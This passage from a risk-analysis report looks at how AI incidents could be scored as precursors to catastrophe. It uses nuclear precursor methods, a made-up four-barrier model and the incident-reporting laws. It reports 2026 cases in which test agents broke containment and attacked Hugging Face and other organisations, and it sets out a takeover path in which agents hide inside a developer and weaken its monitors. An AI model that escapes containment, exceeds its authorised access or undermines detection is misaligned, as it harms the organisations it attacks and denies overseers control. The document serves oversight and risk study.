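Murray, Barrett and colleagues summarize the likelihood estimate as the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. Even this short chain could produce a score for an event. After a real case of misuse, the first two probabilities become 1, so the score is the chance that the misuse causes harm.

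The bands limit what such a score can test, because a tenfold range in the probability means a tenfold range in the score. A record of events would contradict the estimate only if it pointed to a rate well outside the band. Still, a band wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty is a better starting point than a precise figure that nobody can defend.

### Missing scenarios and missing tests

Risk models for AI usually cover a small selection of scenarios, so many of them may give only a lower bound on the total risk, as Jackson and colleagues note. Risk modelers often add a small probability, called a leak term, for routes to harm that they have not listed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set this term to zero in the nine cyber models for simplicity, so those models also leave out unlisted routes. Extreme events matter most for a catastrophe charge. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that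 their method probably underestimates total risk when a few such events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modeling those events separately.

Risk modelers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with a flood model and flood records. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, write that AI risk modeling has no such check, because the catastrophes have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, which has more records, sources disagree about the damage and often leave out whether the attackers used AI.

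Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the parts of a model that can be checked and varying the inputs to see which ones change the result. If changing one probability fivefold barely affects the result, the estimate of that probability doesn't need to be very accurate. These tests can identify a fragile model, but a model that passes them can still be wrong about the world.

The first premise, that there is a model to score events against, therefore holds only in part. Reactor analysts also began with incomplete models, but they had years of equipment failure data and a fairly stable design to apply it to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that established methods of risk analysis have been used comparatively little in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

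### An invented model with four barriers

All nine cyber models begin with a human attacker, but some recent events began with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), leading developers disclosed a series of events between May and September 2026 in which their agents exceeded the limits operators had approved.

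A simple model can show what it would take to score such an event. **All the numbers in it are invented.** Suppose that a company's agents act outside their authorized scope 10 times a year, for example by trying to reach a computer that they have no permission to use. A catastrophe follows only if all four of these things happen:

- containment, such as an isolated test environment, fails (1 time in 10)
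- nobody outside that environment detects the agent in time (1 time in 10)
- the system that the agent reaches is one that can cause a catastrophe (1 time in 100)
- the emergency response fails once the danger becomes clear (1 time in 10)

The annual probability of a catastrophe is 10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the damage is $10 billion, the charge is $1 million a year, the same as for the invented reactor.

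| How far the event goes | Expected number per year | Score: chance of catastrophe from this point |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts outside its scope | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Containment also fails | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Outside detection also fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The agent reaches a system that can cause a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The response also fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

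The third barrier depends on what the agent happens to reach, not on a safeguard that someone built. It counts as a barrier here because the path ends there 99 times in 100. It lowers the result more than any other barrier, and few events get far enough to test it.

The threshold for a precursor determines how much evidence the company will have. It can expect about one precursor a year with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but only one per decade with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

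Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose containment and detection each still fail 1 time in 10, but always together. Both then fail 1 time in 10 instead of 1 time in 100, which raises the annual probability of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 and the fair charge to $10 million. The model has five numbers, so ten pairs could be related in this way.

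The model counts a whole episode as one event, however often the agent tries, so "1 time in 10" refers to a whole episode, not a single try. If containment failed 1 time in 10 on each try, and the tries were independent, an agent that could try seven times would get out more than half the time. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* notes that a high rate of lost control in published test results can mean that agents keep trying to exceed their limits, that the limits are easy to get past, or both. In the invented model, these causes affect different numbers, and a company would need to record attempts and escapes separately to tell them apart.

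Some paths to catastrophe might not begin with a distinct event. People could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, without any agent ever exceeding its authorized scope. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that event trees assume a clear trigger, which may not exist when control is lost gradually. The paper favors methods that examine how people and organizations keep control of a system and how that control could become unsafe. These methods can find weaknesses that an event tree would miss, but they do not by themselves produce a probability that could be used to calculate a charge.

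## AI incident records and the exposure they leave out

To test even the invented model with four barriers, analysts would need to know how often AI agents exceeded their limits and how many hours they ran. No public record of agent incidents gives both numbers. The main databases depend largely on news stories, and recent laws require developers to report only the most serious events. Self-driving cars in California are the clearest exception, because the companies that test them must report both collisions and mileage.

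### Public databases of AI incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and most reports are news stories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so near misses qualify in principle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in the database on October 13, 2025, with 5,300 reports about them.

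The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds events for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor by searching news media. The OECD calls an event an incident only if it led to actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes from a test environment and does no damage could count as an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) but not under the OECD's definition. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts incidents from the AIID by cause and type of harm, which makes them easier to study but adds no independent events.

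The databases also lack a settled rule for counting repeated failures. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, that could count as one incident or 1,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems. The NRC, by contrast, counts a shared fault once for each reactor affected.

Press coverage affects which events enter the AIID. Abraham and colleagues write that the database has too few minor events and too many prominent ones. The number of reports per incident also varies by subject. The 75 self-driving incidents in their study had 565 reports, about 7.5 each, while the 296 deepfake incidents had 1,114, fewer than 4 each. The database can also influence the press. In 2026 an AIID blog post said that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline described the post as a study.

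A larger collection of news would fix only some of this. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of millions of news items in several languages, using keywords and then a language model to find AI incidents. They kept an article as an incident report only if it identified an actor, a type of event, an AI system and either a time or a place. They then grouped articles about the same event so that a widely covered incident would not count many times. Searching in several languages improves coverage outside the English-speaking press, but any news search would still miss an agent that escapes inside a company if staff stop it before a journalist hears about it.

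### Why a count is not a rate

Abraham and colleagues identify three things that determine how many incidents a database contains. In simplified form,

reported events = rate per unit of exposure × exposure × share of events reported

A forecast of risk concerns the rate, but the database shows only the product of all three. Here is an invented example with complete reporting:

| Year | Events | Agent-hours | Events per million agent-hours |
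|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 million | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 million | 10 |

The count doubled, but the rate halved because agent-hours quadrupled. Suppose a fair charge was $1 per agent-hour in the first year, or $1 million in total. In the second year, the fair charge would be 50 cents per agent-hour, or $2 million in total. A regulator who saw only the counts might double the hourly charge to $2 and collect $8 million, four times the fair amount.

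Changes in reporting can mislead in the same way. If the company had reported only half of its events in the first year and all of them in the second, the published count would still have doubled, even though the true rate would have fallen from 40 to 10 events per million hours.

### Self-driving cars in California

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report their total autonomous mileage each year, and face penalties if they don't comply. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how much the AIID reveals about the same industry.

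| Monthly record from January 2019 | AIID | DMV collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Highest count in a month | 4 | 22 |
| Months without an event | 54% | None |
| Dates when the pattern changed | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

The two series had a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Press reports appear with a delay, so the team also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.20, with the AIID two months behind, which was not statistically significant.

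The team then borrowed an idea from public health, where officials with incomplete data classify an epidemic by phase. They defined six phases for a type of AI incident, from no evidence that it occurs to rare and under control, and assigned each month a phase from each record. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.06. (The team reports 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives span only 74.)

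Some of this disagreement comes from differences in scope. The AIID series includes some incidents outside California and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision, which don't belong in the state's record. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of press coverage, but it does show that the AIID count is a poor substitute for the mandatory one.

The mileage let the team calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents stayed flat, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. But the evidence for the decline is weak, because a trend at least this strong in either direction would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate had not changed.

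The team also asked what experts could learn from the AIID alone. They read the incident reports, excluding Tesla cases and those outside California, and identified three turning points: the first incident with a Waymo car in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and the October 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mostly on mileage. That is a reasonable guess about self-driving cars, but a check on a risk forecast can't assume that the risk has not risen. Experts who reason this way can detect growth in use but would probably miss a software update that made every mile more dangerous.

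### Deepfakes and estimated exposure

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure for their second case. They used the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that eight deepfake programs had received on the software site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months because old software falls out of use. They also adjusted for press attention with data on Google searches for "deepfake".

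Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result was the same when the team halved the weights every 6 or 12 months instead.

All these versions still rely on GitHub stars. Many people star a program they never run, and a criminal group can make thousands of fakes without starring anything. If use grew much faster than the number of stars, the adjusted series would show a rise in risk that did not happen. The team therefore says its phases describe reporting relative to the tools' availability, not risk adjusted for exposure. A developer of AI agents would not need such a substitute, because it can count its agents' hours and tasks directly.

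### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a system for reporting adverse events, so that the state could learn what harm AI models do after release. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed later that year, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the law recognizes four kinds:

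- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and the result is death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

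Only the last kind can apply before anyone is hurt. Catastrophic risk has a high threshold, which the Illinois General Assembly's bill text sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a similar threshold in California.

New York and Illinois have copied much of this approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, instead of California's 15 days. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, whose definitions closely follow those of the other two states, according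 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, notes that the Illinois deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties, and the European Commission has published a template for their incident reports. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first now begin in December 2027.

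| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
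| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Only some cases of deception |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as in California |
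| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The attorney general and the state emergency management agency, or the police or a public safety agency in urgent cases | Close to California's |

None of these duties requires a developer to report exposure. A New York report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Knowing about internal use helps because the safeguards around an escape during testing differ from those at a customer's site. But an analyst also needs to know how much the model ran in each setting.

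The thresholds would also leave out most of the events in the invented model. If nobody is hurt and the agents don't deceive the developer, California receives no report when they exceed their scope or break out of containment. The record would look the same whether the agents broke out once a year or ten times, although the fair charge would rise from $1 million to $10 million.

Outside analysts may be unable to score even the incidents that developers report. Illinois will publish aggregated information about the incidents its agency reviews, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the publication must not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. There are good reasons for these limits, but analysts can't calculate a conditional probability for each incident from aggregated information.

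California may soon widen its incident reporting rules. In September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. CalMatters reports that he wanted developers to also report "a range of loss-of-control incidents." The recommendations he released on November 18 include wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but they are not yet law. They would bring more near misses into the record. Analysts could calculate a rate from these only if developers also reported how much their agents ran.

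### Gaps in near-miss reporting

Organizations in mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A count of automated alerts alone would have missed those incidents, and the study could not count incidents that nobody noticed.

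Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for outsiders to report problems, and about half described a dedicated process for investigating incidents. Many policies mentioned logs of prompts or calls to the model. Developers that keep such logs already have most of the data they need to report exposure. However, the policies may not fully reflect what companies do in practice.

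Governments are not much further along. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, rates 24 countries on how well prepared they are for risks from advanced AI. The ratings are based on public information up to August 31, 2026.

| Type of arrangement | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
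|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Sharing risk information and cases across borders, with joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |

The rating combines incident reporting with near-miss sharing, so it doesn't show how many of the six countries have a working system for near misses. It also covers only the arrangements, not how many reports they produce or whether anyone collects exposure data, so a country could rate well even if its reporting office had never received a useful report.

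*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. One remaining task, according to the report, is to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Comparison with a nuclear event report

Even with more AI incident reports, a regulator would still need enough detail to score the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare three designs for an AI incident report: draft templates from the European Commission, a framework from the OECD and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The table compares these with the information the NRC's analysts use.

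| Information | US reactor events | Proposed AI incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | Every operator files a licensee event report under the same criteria | Each of the three designs has its own fields |
| State of the equipment | Analysts can establish which safety equipment failed, worked or was out for maintenance | The Commission asks for the product and software version, CSET for technical documents, and the OECD for the system's use and autonomy |
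| Duration | Analysts trace a fault back to its start and count up to one year | The Commission asks for start, end and detection dates but does not define them |
| Later correction | Operators can comment on preliminary analyses of precursors, and analysts allow for faults found after the event | The Commission expects an initial report and a final one with the root cause |
| Exposure | The NRC knows how long each reactor has run | Not among the fields compared |

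The end date is undefined, and the choice of definition could change a score considerably. It might mean the day the harm stopped or the day the developer fixed the system. Suppose a monitoring tool misses an agent's actions for one afternoon, and engineers repair the tool 60 days later. The harm lasted an afternoon, but the tool could have missed other agents' actions at any point in those 60 days.

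Information about safeguards is harder to obtain. The questions about causes in these designs cover what went wrong, and the OECD's framework lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. To score an event, an analyst also has to know what still worked. The score for the broken relief valve at South Texas, for example, depended partly on how long the other valve was also out of service. An AI report would need similar detail about containment, monitoring and emergency shutdown.

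AI incident reports also start with something that has already gone wrong in use. Most reactor precursors in 2024, by contrast, were degraded conditions, found before anything else had gone wrong. A developer might similarly discover that its agents' containment had been switched off by mistake for a tenth of a year, although no agent took advantage of it. In the invented model, losing containment raises the annual probability of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over a tenth of a year the increase is

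(1/1,000 − 1/10,000) × 1/10 = 9 in 100,000

This score is nine times that of an agent that exceeds its scope while containment is working. But nothing happened that a news database would record, and none of the laws in the earlier table would require a report.

### What an AI report would need for scoring

A report that an analyst could score would need at least these fields:

- the model and its version, the tools it could use and the permissions it had
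- what the agent did, and how many times it tried
- whether each safeguard on the path worked, failed, was switched off or was never tested
- when the event or fault began, when somebody noticed it and when it ended
- any other safeguards that were out of action during that time
- whether it happened in a test, in the developer's own work or at a customer's site

Sidhu and colleagues propose two further features that would help. Reporters would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and the receiving agency would number the first report so that later corrections stay attached to it. Under a 72-hour deadline, a developer will often have to guess whether a safeguard failed or was already off, and analysts should be able to see which answers were guesses.

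Exposure belongs in a separate, regular report that every developer files, even those with no incidents. Suppose ten companies each run their agents for 1 million hours, and two of them have five events each. The industry's rate is 10 events in 10 million hours, or 1 per million. If only the two companies with events reported their hours, the rate would appear to be 10 events in 2 million hours, or 5 per million, and any charge based on it would be five times too high. California avoids this error for self-driving cars by collecting mileage separately from collisions.

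The choice of unit also matters, because AI agents can do more in an hour as they improve. Suppose a company's agents run for 1 million hours in one year, complete 10 million tasks and cause 20 events. The next year they run for 2 million hours, complete 40 million tasks and cause 50 events. The rate per million hours rises from 20 to 25, while the rate per million tasks falls from 2 to 1.25. Analysts should use the same unit as the forecast they are testing, which they can do more easily if the developer reports both hours and tasks.

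Total hours and tasks can still combine agents with very different abilities to cause harm. An agent that edits text in a sealed environment adds hours but has almost no chance of reaching an outside computer. If a company runs many more such agents, its overall incident rate will fall even if its agents with internet access are as dangerous as before. Developers would therefore need to report hours and tasks separately for agents with different permissions.

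## Which AI incidents lie on a path to catastrophe, and how to score them

An AI incident can help test a forecast of catastrophe only if it involves safeguards that also lie on a path to that catastrophe. Most events in the public databases involve no such safeguards, but the escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 did. The invented model with four barriers gives the best-known escape a score of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, depending on how soon somebody has to notice an escape for detection to count as a success.

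### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. For every accident that causes a major injury, he wrote, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle, and many conclude from it that preventing the small accidents at the bottom will also prevent the large one at the top. If the same were true of AI, a regulator could estimate the risk of a catastrophe by counting every AI incident and multiplying by a fixed ratio.

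The safety engineer Fred Manuele, who reviewed Heinrich's work decades later, reported that nobody could find the data behind the ratio. A second criticism is that small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had relied on its low injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, and a refinery can reduce falls by giving its workers better boots without changing the chance of an explosion.

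The triangle does hold in some places. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied records from more than 25,000 mining sites and found that a site's less serious injuries helped predict later deaths there. A likely reason is that vehicles, machinery and falling rock cause both minor injuries and deaths in mines.

We can therefore learn about a large event from a small one if the same barriers protect against both. The NRC's scoring method already works this way. If an event affects nothing on an accident path, it leaves every probability in the model unchanged and so adds nothing to the estimated risk, however much harm it did.

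Deepfake fraud can ruin its victims, but it does not involve containing an agent or detecting an escape, so 300 such frauds would not change the invented model's estimate. An agent's attempt to reach a computer without permission scores 1 in 100,000, even if it harms nobody. Which incidents count depends on the path being modeled. A model of terrorists who use AI would have other barriers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and an analyst would learn little about those from an agent's escape.

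### The attack on Hugging Face, barrier by barrier

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack.

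The attack counts as one event in the invented model because the agents shared a break in containment and worked together. If an analyst scored 700 separate events at 1 in 10,000 each, the sum would be 7%, as if the remaining barriers had faced 700 independent trials.

OpenAI's technical report and the disclosures by Hugging Face show what happened at each barrier.

| Barrier | What happened | Result |
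|---|---|---|
| Containment | Agents reached the public internet on July 8, and other agents had done so on May 26 | Failed |
| Detection by OpenAI | Alerts on June 27 and July 5 did not end the tests, and the alert that did came on July 19 | Failed until after the attack |
| Detection by Hugging Face | The company noticed the intrusion by itself and cut off access on July 13 | Worked, perhaps too late |
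| What the agents could reach | They reached servers, private code and some private data | No system known to be able to cause a catastrophe |
| Emergency response | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 | Worked, though it did not face a catastrophe |

OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts before the attack. On June 27, staff traced one to the tests but decided they did not need to stop testing. After the alert on July 5, they took a compromised service offline and made repairs, but the tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. As at Three Mile Island, the equipment worked but people misjudged what it showed. A model that counted only whether an alarm sounded would have scored detection as a success.

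The safeguards that OpenAI uses for its customers were off, because the tests measured what the models could do without them. The attack is therefore poor evidence about how well those safeguards work.

### Two scores for the same attack

The case for the lower score is that an outsider caught the agents before they reached anything that could cause a catastrophe. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring, partly based on AI, flagged the intrusion. The company removed the intruders and found no evidence of tampering with public models. Schneier reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the hacking tests. On this reading, detection worked, so it keeps its ordinary 1 in 10 chance of failing, like the generators that start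 in the reactor example. The score is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

The timing of the intrusion supports the higher score. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the first action against the company at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI's report shows the agents first running commands on the company's servers on the afternoon of July 11. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers, and it took Hugging Face about another 33 hours to cut them off. If those servers had controlled something far more dangerous, 33 hours might well have been enough for a disaster.

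Luck may also have helped. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, more than a day before Hugging Face cut them off, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI could have shut them down, but it did not know its agents were involved. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. If detection failed, only the last two barriers remain, and the score is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000.

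The invented model requires detection "in time" but sets no deadline. If the deadline is the catastrophe itself, detection will hardly ever count as a failure, because almost every event analysts hear about was noticed before a catastrophe. The record would then rarely show that detection is weaker than the model assumes. A better deadline is the moment when the agent gains control of the system it has reached. By that standard detection failed, and the higher score is easier to defend. But a regulator would have to set the deadline before an event, because setting it afterward would amount to choosing the score.

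Analysts who cannot agree could weight the two readings. If q is the probability that detection failed, the score is

q × 1/1,000 + (1 − q) × 1/10,000

If q is one half, the result is 5.5 in 10,000. For a catastrophe that costs $10 billion, the expected loss from the event is $1 million on the lower reading, $5.5 million with equal weights and $10 million on the higher reading.

Independent evidence about detection would narrow the range. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, and their review did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards. Most of the evidence about detection, the barrier that decides the score, therefore comes from the two companies involved, and both would look better if detection had worked.

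OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the NRC's rules, equipment added after an event does not count toward the score, so the new monitoring does not change the score for July. If tests confirm that it works, it is a reason to lower the forecast for next year.

An analyst could also treat the broken containment as a lasting fault. If containment gave no protection from May 26 until the repairs of July 5, and again from July 8 to July 20, the fault lasted about 52 days. In the invented model, losing containment adds 9 in 10,000 to the annual probability of a catastrophe, so 52 days add about 1.3 in 10,000. This is close to the lower score, but it assumes that agents exceed their scope only 10 times a year. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests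 alone. If they exceeded their scope 1,000 times a year, the same fault would score 1.3 in 100, so the score for a lasting fault can't be trusted without data on how often agents exceed their scope.

### A path through the developer's own systems

Cotra, one of the investigators, published a much more alarming assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the kind of cheating that agents did in tests six months earlier. This is a personal judgment of how far the behavior has progressed, not a 1 in 2 chance of catastrophe. On the higher reading, the attack also got past two of the four barriers in the invented model, which is halfway by count. Its score is still only 1 in 1,000, because the two remaining barriers together stop 999 paths in 1,000.

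Cotra also describes a different path, in which agents first establish a hidden presence inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to find them. Newer models then join them, and the agents gradually come to control the company as it hands more of its work to AI. Cotra expects the most capable agents to be able to take the first step within about six months. She says the agents in July made little effort to hide from people or plan that far ahead.

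The invented model does not include this path, because its third barrier concerns outside systems. The important event on Cotra's path might be one that received less attention. OpenAI reports that on July 19 agents gained administrator-level control over part of the company's research infrastructure. That happened after the period that METR and Redwood examined. To score it, analysts would have to draw a new event tree, as the NRC's analysts did for reactor events that fitted none of their existing trees. They would also need the probability that a hidden presence survives a company's efforts to remove it, which no operating record provides.

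### One precursor or several

Other developers soon disclosed breaches too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its past cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that six of 141,006 runs were affected, in three incidents that each involved unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests, both involving a contractor called Irregular. Anthropic says Irregular was a partner in its tests as well.

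The Anthropic breaches show that a less dramatic event can score as high or higher. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the intrusions began in April and that two of the three organizations had not noticed them. Anthropic found them only in late July. If that account is right, both containment and outside detection failed in two of the incidents, so those two each score 1 in 1,000 without any argument about timing. All three incidents came from just six runs, while the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents.

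The four victims also provide a small test of the model's assumption that detection fails 1 time in 10. Two did not notice the breach. If the assumption were right, two or more failures in four would occur only about 5% of the time. If detection instead failed half the time, every escape would score five times as high, and the event's score on the lower reading would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Four victims are too few to settle the rate, and these four may be unusual.

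How many precursors these cases count as depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts all three Anthropic breaches in a single entry and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Each breach was a separate opportunity for something worse to happen, so each gets its own score. But if one contractor's mistake left several environments open, the breaches count as a single piece of evidence about how often containment fails. The eight reactor precursors from the 2003 blackout likewise had a single cause.

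Suppose that Meta and Google had one breach each, which makes six with Anthropic's three and OpenAI's one. If every breach except OpenAI's came from Irregular's environments, the record may contain only two independent failures of containment, and a failure rate estimated from six would be three times too high. The number of independent failures could be anywhere from two to six, because sharing a contractor does not prove that the breaches shared a cause.

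One mistake by a shared contractor could also remove the containment at several developers in the same week, a risk that counting failures separately would hide. In the extreme case above, five of the six AI breaches would have a shared cause, far more than the 2% to 20% that Ayoub and colleagues assumed for reactor equipment.

The breaches also differ in cause. At OpenAI, agents overcame containment that was meant to hold them, while Anthropic's environments were open by mistake. Agents are likely to overcome containment more often as they become more capable, but careful checks before each test could prevent most mistakes like Anthropic's, however capable the agents are. An analyst should therefore estimate the two rates separately.

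Even breaches with the same cause can provide separate evidence about later steps. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the breaches involved three Claude models, and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model's restraint can therefore act as a barrier, although the invented risk model does not include it.

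A model can also be a shared cause of incidents, because a flaw learned in training is present in every copy, like a design defect in a pump used at every plant. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI called other incidents, at Irregular and at the UK AI Security Institute, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Though the events were separate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model took part in both the attack and the institute's incident. OpenAI found that some of the behavior behind the attack had become more common during training because agents were rewarded for it.

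The dates of these disclosures can differ from the dates of the events. Anthropic searched for breaches because of an announcement by OpenAI, and found some that were up to three months old. Counting by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in escapes in July, but part of that rise came from developers starting to search.

### Tests with a known number of runs

One advantage of tests over incidents in ordinary use is that the number of runs is known. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident during testing in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts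 failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

Ten of 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%, but the true uncertainty is larger because all the runs used the same two hacking challenges. The split of 17 actions to two doesn't show that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model, unless both models had a similar number of runs.

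The AISI rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Most of the gap probably exists because the two counts measure different things. AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including those that failed, while Anthropic counted runs connected to a successful breach. AISI also deliberately gave its agents open internet access, whereas Anthropic's review covered runs in which a model could have obtained it. Using 8% as the chance of a breach in a risk model would confuse the first step on the path with a later one.

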